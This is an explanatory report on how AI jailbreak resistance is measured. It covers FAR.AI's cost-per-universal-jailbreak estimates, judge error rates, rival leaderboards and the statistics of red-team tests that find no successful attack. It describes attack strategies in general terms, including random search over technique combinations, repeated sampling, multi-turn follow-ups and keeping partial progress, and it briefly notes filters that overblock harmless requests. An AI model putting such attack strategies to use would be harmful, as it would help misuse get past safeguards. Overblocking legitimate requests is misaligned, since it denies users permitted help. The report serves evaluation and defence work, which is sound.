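FAR.AI calculated its prices in two different ways. The $58 and $278 figures are averages, found by dividing the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. The averages are flawed as a measure of difficulty because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and because ten minor variations on a single trick count as ten finds.

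The second calculation estimates what an economical attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak. This imaginary attacker takes combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker goes on to 103 requests in all, which is enough to tell a jailbreak that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

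price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried.

As an invented example, suppose one attempt costs 20 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the first check, and one combination in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average and works through 50 combinations, for 875 attempts and $175. Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the successful combinations closely resemble each other, because a model with one weakness that ten combinations exploit is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses.

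The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the average spend per jailbreak was $24, while the modelled cost of finding one was $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap first check and ran the full test on every combination would pay $954. FAR.AI tried many other settings, and the order of the models never changed. The figures leave out labour and the work of building the toolkit, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

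When a search finds no universal jailbreaks, the second formula would divide by zero. FAR.AI instead uses a standard statistical bound: if a search finds nothing, the expected number of finds could still be as high as about three, at 95% confidence. Using three instead of zero gives a minimum cost of roughly $14,200. The same minimum appears wherever random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to FAR.AI's search method, and an attacker with a better one might spend much less.

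FAR.AI's headline gap, from $58 to more than $14,000, mixes the two calculations. When the modelled cost is used for both sides, the models that were not broken would cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology there was no measurable gap. The contrast is still very large, but "over a hundredfold" fits only some of the comparisons with Grok.

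### How well the judge worked

FAR.AI used three automated judges, all running on a small OpenAI model. The first scored how fully the answer complied with the request, the second assessed whether it stayed on the subject, and the third measured how much of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three.

To check this arrangement, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. They then re-examined the 84 responses where they had disagreed with the judges, without knowing which way the disagreement had gone, and reversed 18 of their labels. The judges agreed with the final labels 89% of the time. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The second review was a sensible precaution, but because it covered only disagreements, it could only make the judges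 look more accurate.

When a judge misses some successful attacks, a jailbreak has to work on more than 75% of requests to reach the 75% threshold. If the misses were spread evenly across attacks, it would have to work on about 98%. In biology the judges missed a third of real successes, so on the same assumption even a jailbreak that worked on every request would average only 67%. The assumption is probably too harsh, since strong jailbreaks may produce fuller answers that are easier to recognise, and the same procedure did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the published counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high, and the zeros in biology are weaker evidence of resistance than the other zeros.

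The check can't measure how often the judges would miss a successful attack on an Anthropic or OpenAI model. It included 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, but by the final labels none of them was a successful attack. The labellers first marked five GPT-5.5 responses as successes that the judges had missed, then reversed all five on a second look.

### A floor, not a certificate

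FAR.AI set a pass mark for its test, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques reliably gets dangerous help from its model. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet the standard with defences that their competitors already use and have described publicly. These include filters separate from the model and monitors that check its reasoning before it answers. A product that fails the standard is therefore open to attacks that other companies have learned to stop.

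Passing shows much less. FAR.AI's announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Every attack in it is fixed, including the follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because each requires a repeated search against a live system, which was too expensive across 1,500 attacks and 360 goals. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

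The omission matters most for the models that passed. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although experts at the AI Security Institute had built one in six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test, so the two teams may not have attacked the same defences. But a model could still pass FAR.AI's test and have a weakness that experts can find in a working day.

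Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, told WIRED that the findings were not "a comprehensive assessment" of how safe Gemini is, because some jailbreaks do more harm than others. He added that the company does extensive red-teaming and uses several layers of protection. Anthropic's spokesperson was happier with the findings and credited sustained investment in safeguards.

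Shah is right that the test is not comprehensive, and FAR.AI agrees. His point about severity is also valid, because the judges checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would have helped somebody build a weapon. Some of the 249 successes against Gemini may therefore have been of little use to an attacker. However, his objection doesn't explain why two competing systems had no universal jailbreaks when they faced the same requests and attacks. The result is still evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards were relatively weak in July 2026.

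### Two newer scoreboards

Developers have since replaced the models that FAR.AI tested in July. Gray Swan's tracker has more recent results, with safety reports on 78 models by early December. Two of its benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold against jailbreak attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons, some in a single message and others over several turns. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2.3% and 3.3%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

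Gray Swan takes the attacks for its tests from its public contests, where people have refined them against real refusals. But when Gray Swan reuses an attack on a later model, the attack is not adapted to that model's defences, so the test is more like a fixed one. In the contests' separate results, break rates per attempt among the 24 models ranked in November ran from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

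The company keeps its benchmark prompts private so that developers can't train their models on them. FAR.AI instead described its goals and techniques publicly but withheld the details of attacks that worked. Secrecy keeps a test from going stale, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the prompts are realistic or the judge is accurate.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December. The company, which compares AI models on many measures, combined four public tests with one of its own that uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers harms that almost everybody condemns and leaves out matters of judgment such as political bias. It differs from FAR.AI's leaderboard mainly by also including harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone, so the index averages the share of harmful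 requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

Counting answers to harmless requests makes the index more useful for choosing a product but less useful for measuring only how hard a model is to break. In an invented example, refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the score and answering harmless ones for 30%. A model that refuses every harmful request but answers only 40% of the harmless ones scores 82. A model that refuses 90% and answers 95% scores 91.5, although it is easier to misuse. FAR.AI's test, by contrast, used only harmful goals, so it can't show whether Anthropic's filters, which blocked every plain request, would also have blocked a chemistry student's harmless questions. One Anthropic model at first answered only 37% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, which suggests that such overblocking is a real concern.

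### Where the tests agree

Independent testers agree that resistance varies widely between models released within months of each other. The security company F5 Labs (2026) publishes an index of resistance to common attacks, where higher scores are better. In July the latest flagship models ranged from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16.25 for Grok 4.3, although their general performance was much closer. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), updated in August, gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 98.01. FAR.AI and F5 Labs both placed Anthropic's models near the top and Grok near the bottom. Both used common attacks, so their agreement is good evidence about resistance to such attacks but little evidence about resistance to skilled people who adapt.

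OpenAI also did better than Google in both comparisons that include the two companies, FAR.AI's in July and Gray Swan's in November, which tested newer models. These figures can't show whether Google narrowed the gap between July and November, because FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks and Gray Swan measured single attempts.

Open-weight models tend to do badly. When FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in May, low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026). One public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. Open-weight models also fared worst in Gray Swan's tests of AI agents, according to Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026). But open-weight models differ widely. In Arena's December ranking, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company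 Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, while MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2%.

Part of the gap between open and closed models comes from how they are tested. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer has added, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The results fairly reflect what a determined attacker faces, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but they do not show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

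### Where they cannot be lined up

FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's scores can't be converted into one another. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol in July, while Gray Swan measured a 1.4% break rate on chemical weapons for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That doesn't mean OpenAI's safeguards got worse. FAR.AI's measure focuses on failures that an attacker can rely on, so it would record a zero for a model that gives one bad answer in 70 attempts but has no single jailbreak that works on three-quarters of requests. Gray Swan's measure is more sensitive to such occasional failures.

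Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), a study of 15 closed models, argues that the most widely used safety benchmarks understate the risk from persistent attackers because each test is a single message. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that results depend on the language of the request and on whether the model is handling text or images. A ranking based on English text prompts may not hold for users who upload images or write in another language.

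The results conflict most on biology, which looks like the best-defended domain in FAR.AI's tests. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, describes a July test in which Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model resisted completely. Both findings can be true because FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that succeeded across most of its 72 biology goals. It also used scripted follow-ups and a judge that missed a third of real successes in biology. A chatbot could therefore leak information in many separate conversations and still show no universal jailbreak.

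## What does a test with no successful attacks prove?

A test in which every attack fails puts an upper limit on how often similar attacks would succeed, but it can't show that no attack works. FAR.AI, for instance, tried 1,000 attacks in a random search and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. How reassuring this result is depends on the number of independent tries and whether the same attacks would have beaten a weaker system.

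### The rule of three

Suppose each attack on a system has the same chance p of succeeding, and one attempt has no effect on the next. Each attack then fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attacks fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p so high that n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

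upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation, known as the rule of three, comes from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a particular complication can't rule out a risk of about 6%.

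The upper limit on the success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174, after 520 failed attacks, and 0.3% after 1,000. FAR.AI's toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, so even a rate of 0.3% would leave about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The limit also does not cover attacks that nobody could assemble from the toolkit.

The result doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the upper limit, because the calculation ignores how likely the various rates were before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit to be cautious may give analysts bad answers in later decisions. It recommends stating prior beliefs openly, since supposedly neutral ones can conflict. After 520 failed attacks, someone who initially considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.19%. Another common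 neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that.

### When a clean benchmark means something

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change somebody's mind about a system. She compares two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of the test succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent trials all fail, the likelihood ratio is

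[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur puts the unsafe hypothesis in the numerator, so a ratio below 1 favours safety. In her notation, the failed week-long burglary in the bank example has a ratio of 1/3 instead of 3.

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose an unsafe system gives harmful answers to 1% of such requests and an acceptable system to 0.5%. If none of the 520 requests gets a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.073. Someone who had thought the system equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable should lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

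The difference comes from how many harmful answers an unsafe system would normally give. At a 1% harm rate, it would give about five in 520, so getting none would be surprising. At 0.1%, it would average about 0.5, and 59% of such systems would give none.

Kaur calculates how many independent prompts a tester would need, all without a harmful answer, to support claims of different strength:

| Claim | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
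|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the system is unsafe halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe system would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, the last row applies. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every claim at a 1% harm rate but only the weakest at 0.1%. She takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum. Even a test of that size couldn't halve the odds if the harm rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

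These figures assume that an acceptable system is half as harmful as an unsafe one. That choice is arbitrary, but the conclusion about rare harms still holds if it changes. If an acceptable system never gave a harmful answer, a clean result on 520 prompts would still give a ratio of only 0.59 at a harm rate of 0.1%. Uncertainty about the harm rates is a more serious problem. Kaur took hers from the few published estimates, and she acknowledges that nobody has good figures for the most dangerous subjects. A developer who doesn't know the rate can't tell which column of the table applies.

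Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. She measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. At a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts gives 3.78 bits and a single harmful answer gives 2.77. Both results favour safety at that rate, because an unsafe system would have given about five harmful answers, so the comparison is less striking than it sounds. Kaur explains this in the body of the paper, but in the abstract she says only that the clean result outweighs "a single reproduced failure". One harmful answer in 520 counts against the system only when the harm rate in question is below about 0.27%. When the rate is below about 0.13%, as it would be for rare and severe harms, one harmful answer is stronger evidence against the system than a clean result would be in its favour.

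### An attack that beats every system

The formula does not require a fixed list of prompts. The trial could be a week of work by experts who adapt to what they see. Then q₁ is the chance that such a campaign breaks an unsafe system, and q₀ is the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. Kaur's central point is that a failed campaign is informative only if those two chances are far apart.

In her hypothetical example, one team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A second team also breaks 90% of unsafe systems, but breaks 85% of acceptable ones.

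| Test in which nothing succeeded | q₁ | q₀ | Likelihood ratio | Evidence for safety | Chance of "unsafe", from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 3.78 bits | 7% |
| 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 90% | 1 | none | 50% |

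One failed campaign by the first team is better evidence of safety than five by the second team, and provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a 0.1% harm rate. A developer who reported only how often each team breaks unsafe systems would give the same figure for both. That figure doesn't show how well an attack distinguishes good systems from bad ones, because an attack that beats every system would also have a high success rate.

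If the second team's campaigns succeed 85% of the time even against acceptable systems, the five straight failures it saw should happen less than once in 10,000 tries. Anyone who sees that result should suspect a broken test before concluding anything about the system. Kaur's formula leaves this possibility out, because it treats q₁ and q₀ as known.

### What counts as one trial

An expert who sends 100 messages, each written in response to the last answer, has made one trial, not 100. The messages aren't independent, because if the expert misunderstands the defence at the start, all of them may fail for that reason. In Kaur's method, a second trial has to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over. She thinks counting each message as a trial is the most likely way her method will be misused in a developer's favour.

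If someone counted the expert's 100 messages as independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 3%. But the messages make up one campaign, so the upper limit on the chance that another like it would succeed is 95%. Five failed campaigns bring the limit down to 45%, and it takes 29 to bring it below 10%. A few failed campaigns can still be good evidence, as Kaur's first team illustrates, but only if the developer knows how often such campaigns succeed elsewhere.

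Tests that use fixed prompts have a milder version of the same problem. Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, and a system that refuses one variation on a template will probably refuse the others. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that, in the extreme case where all the questions in a group always get the same result as each other, the whole group counts as one observation.

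Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly results within a group agree. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With groups of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

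This correction is only approximate for rare events, and Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of success vary from group to group. In that model, an unsafe system with a 1% harm rate would pass the 520 prompts about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.5% if the prompts were independent.

Real clustering can be much stronger. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. Answers to the same prompt were so alike that the 2,400 responses carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. The study wasn't a safety test, but safety testers also sample the same prompt repeatedly. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit which found that a security benchmark for AI agents repeated one fixed attack dozens of times, although its creators had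 described a diverse suite of attacks. A perfect score on that benchmark would therefore show resistance to only one attack.

### Why a test needs a positive control

A null result is no evidence of safety if the test would have found nothing in any system. To check for this, testers can run the same attacks on a positive control, a system they already know to be vulnerable. The share of trials that succeed against it is an estimate of q₁.

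FAR.AI's comparison had something close to a positive control, because the random attacks that failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shows that the attacks could work, which makes their failure against the first two models much better evidence of resistance than it would have been alone. The exception is biology, where random search broke none of the four models, so there was no working control.

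Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none publish how often their attacks succeed against these models. Nearly any attack would succeed against a model without any safety training, so a success there shows only that the software runs. A control with one realistic weakness is more useful, because it tests whether the attackers can find the kind of fault that might remain in a finished product. But q₁ is still an estimate from a different system. If the new model recognises the test and behaves better than usual, the control will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

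Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers need a system they already know is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀ when there is no good estimate. This may understate the strength of the evidence, which is safer than overstating it.

Testing a system whose correct result is known can also expose mistakes in the scoring. In the benchmark that *Silent Failures* describes, the auditors noticed that a system with no defences was scored as wrongly blocking harmless actions at a high rate. That system couldn't block anything, so the score had to be wrong.

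### What developers report

Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published with their models, from GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2023 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. She looked for the numbers a reader needs to interpret a harm rate. She found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the documents reported how closely the results of related trials agreed. She calls the review preliminary, and it includes none of the longer system cards from 2026.

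Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why an exact count may still not be enough. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and counted four prompts on which a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate that matters to users is the share of responses that are harmful, which can't be calculated from the card. If a prompt counted whenever any of its five responses was harmful, that share could be anywhere from 4 in 1,640 (0.24%) to 20 in 1,640 (1.2%).

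Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, made a similar check on more recent documents. Singh looked for one claim of a zero or reassuringly low result from each of eight developers, published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the claims came with a count:

- OpenAI reported no successes in 10 attempts at one task.
- Anthropic reported that its model solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, with 30 tries at each.
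- Google DeepMind reported that its model solved none of 13 hacking challenges, with several tries at each.

Four other developers gave no number of trials in the claim that Singh selected, and Singh found no suitable document from the eighth, Mistral. The tests mostly measured what a model can do, not whether its safeguards resist attack, but readers face the same problem with both. Counting each task or attempt as an independent trial would give upper limits of 26% for OpenAI, 53% for Anthropic and 21% for Google DeepMind. Singh warns against this because repeated attempts at one task and single results on different tasks measure different things. Singh also took the earliest suitable document from each developer, so the check can't show how common such reporting is.

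Kaur proposes a template that a developer would complete for each kind of harm and each model. Its main entries are:

- the harm, the threat model and the method of attack
- what counts as one trial, with exact numbers of trials and successes, and how many answers the testers sampled per prompt
- how strongly related trials agree, and an upper limit that allows for it
- how often the method succeeds against a named positive control, and an estimate or upper limit for an acceptable system
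- the resulting likelihood ratio, and the strongest claim it supports
- how the results change when testers reword the prompts or use unfamiliar kinds of attack.

If the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, the developer would have to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur writes that laboratories already hold everything the template asks for. That is true of the counts, which would cost nothing to publish, but doubtful for q₀, which she elsewhere admits is hard to estimate. Even with q₀ left blank, the template would be a large improvement on the documents she reviewed, because readers could at least calculate an upper limit themselves.

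### Attackers who do not draw at random

The rule of three assumes that future attacks will come from the same source as the tested ones, in the same proportions. Kaur points out that without some link between the test and real use, a null result places no limit on the harm rate in deployment. A system that refused every prompt in the test could still comply with every request of a kind the test left out.

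Kaur also measured how far two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, prompts within the test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weaker evidence against the test sets than it may seem, because the queries came from ordinary users, and a good set of attacks ought to look different from ordinary use. She accepts this and says nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare with.

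A determined attacker will look for whatever works. If one attack in 10,000 succeeds, a random sample of 1,000 will include no successful attacks about 90% of the time, but someone who already knows of one that works needs only one try. The success rate among randomly chosen attacks helps estimate how long an unskilled search would take, but not how likely a skilled attacker is to succeed.

Attackers can also try the same prompt many times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that prompts which seem to fail often have a small chance of working, so enough attempts will eventually produce a harmful answer. They used this to estimate risk from tests in which no attack succeeded. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, rather than only whether it failed, and extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to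 a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

A developer with this kind of access can therefore distinguish between two clean results that look identical from outside, such as one where the riskiest prompt may have had a one-in-a-million chance of working and one where it may have had a one-in-fifty chance. The method still assumes that attackers don't adapt and that their prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked.

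In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each harmful request and used the results to predict how many requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack did worse than another on a single try against GPT-4.1-mini but overtook it by the fifteenth. A test that allows one try per request may therefore miss the attack that is most dangerous when repeated. Their method doesn't work if no attempt succeeds, because it estimates how quickly risk grows from the differences in success between requests, and there would be no differences to measure.

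Persistence is more dangerous still if the attacker can keep partial progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analysed tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task. In their example, the task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten tries at each. They asked how many attempts the agent could make in real use before these results no longer supported a claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps each step it has completed.

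The same arithmetic applies to a person who has to get past several safeguards in turn. Suppose there are four safeguards, each attempt to get past one has a 5% chance of working, and the attacker can make 100 attempts. If any failure sends the attacker back to the first safeguard, the chance of getting past all four is below 0.1%. If the attacker can save each success and continue from there, the chance is 74%. A test with no successful attacks is therefore more reassuring when the developer can show that a failed attempt sets the attacker back, for example by getting their account banned.

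An attacker may also wait until testing is over. Singh proves that no finite test can rule out an adversary who does nothing unusual until the system has passed and then acts. A more demanding statistical test doesn't help, because the record up to that point is the same as for a system that nobody is attacking. Someone with a working jailbreak could similarly keep it secret until after release. Only monitoring after release can deal with attackers who wait.

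### What one success proves

These assumptions aren't needed when an attack succeeds. If a tester gets a harmful answer and can get it again, the weakness exists, whether or not the attack was typical or the trials were independent. One such attack refutes the claim that no jailbreak exists, but no number of failed attacks can prove that claim, because it covers every possible attack.

Kaur expresses the difference as a likelihood ratio. The hypotheses are now that the system can produce the harmful output under some attack, and that it can't under any. If it can't, a test can record a success only through an error, such as a judge mistaking a harmless answer for a harmful one. If such errors happen 1% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the weakness exists by up to 100. A null result barely changes those odds when successes are rare, because a system with a rare weakness would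 usually pass too. Reproducing the attack makes an error less likely, especially if a different person checks the answer.

But a successful attack proves only that one version of a system had one weakness. It doesn't show how often ordinary attackers would find that weakness, how much harm the resulting answer would do, or whether the system is worse than its competitors. When Kaur's second team breaks a system, the odds that the system is unsafe rise by a factor of only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, because that team breaks nearly everything. Its success is therefore almost no help in choosing between products.

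## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, because the two rates measure different things or measure the same thing badly. If attacks succeed 10% of the time against one AI product and 30% against another, someone choosing between them could therefore be wrong to conclude that the first is harder to break.

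### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use their clinical-trial analogy to show the assumptions behind a comparison. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Claiming that other patients would benefit too is an inference, and claiming that the new treatment is better is a further judgement, which also depends on side effects and cost. Neither claim would be credible if the researchers had measured survival after two years in one group and three years in the other.

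An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. Statisticians call this underlying probability the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues want the threat model to specify what counts as success, the range of harmful requests an attacker might make, and the attacker's access and resources. Testers also need a rule for combining results. For example, they need to decide whether one success in 50 tries at a request counts as a success for that request.

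A comparison is meaningful if it has both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the difference between the two estimands would help answer the question at hand. A clinical trial that compares two-year survival with three-year survival lacks this. Measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those estimands accurately. A trial lacks it if some dead patients are recorded as alive. Enrolling more patients would fix neither problem, because a larger sample reduces only random error.

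### One try or many

Suppose each try at a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of success. Someone who asks once then has a 2% chance of succeeding, but someone who keeps asking, for 50 tries, has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. Both figures correctly describe the same system. Comparing one system's 2% with another's 64% would therefore not show which is more resistant, because the figures cover different numbers of tries.

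Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded for 89% of requests, compared with 31% for an established rival attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack collected 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the rival attack collected only one. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in about 98% of cases, so the two figures don't establish which attack is better.

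Huang and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model generates text and reported that some made it more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, taking 49 responses to every request at each setting. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's wording is), but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and a small chance is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

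Repeated tries may also account for much of the apparent power of sophisticated jailbreaks. A large study of 17 jailbreak methods allowed roughly 50 tries with each method but sent each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, at a high temperature, to one of the models that had seemed safest. They got at least one successful response for 83% of requests, compared with 88% for the study's best jailbreak. The two results came from different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but the study should have given the plain requests as many tries as the jailbreaks.

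Changing the number of tries can even reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Against one model, an attack that rewords requests had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for an attack that uses a fictional scenario. The rewording attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, while the fictional attack was allowed only one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewording attack's success rate was 16% and the fictional attack's was 66%. The researchers had also cut the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

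### How a judge distorts the gap

Suppose a judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures. If the true success rate is 2%, the observed rate will be on average

0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.7%.

If errors in judging attacks make a true success rate of 2% appear as 4.7%, and a true rate of 4% appear as 6.5%, the second system is twice as easy to break as the first, but its observed rate is only 1.4 times as high. False alarms, which are failed attacks judged as successes, matter most when attacks rarely work, because there are so many failures to misjudge. Here they make up more than half of the first system's observed rate.

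Some judges are much less accurate than others. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 279 responses. The judge wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless responses and missed 14.8% of the violations, so a system that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail about 10% of the time. *JailMeter* (2026) ran eight judging methods on the same dataset. One method caught only 26% of the successful attacks. Another caught 99%, but only 29% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

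If a judge has the same error rates on every system, it narrows the gap between their measured attack success rates but usually keeps the systems in the right order. Error rates that vary between systems are a bigger problem. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. On system A, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured success rates are therefore 46% for A and 60% for B, although the true rates are equal. The researchers also cite a study in which one judge gave success rates of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

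In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on only 1,437. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses, partly because the sample left out everything the original judge had not flagged, including obvious refusals, which are the easiest to judge. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the response, which is more worrying for comparisons. On answers to plain requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for one model and 58% for another.

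False alarms distort a measured success rate much more when an attack gets many tries. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of failed attempts as successes and its errors are independent, it has a 78% chance of marking at least one success in 50 responses from a system that resists every attempt. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that generates many candidate responses looked the most successful, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

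### Harmless requests and useless answers

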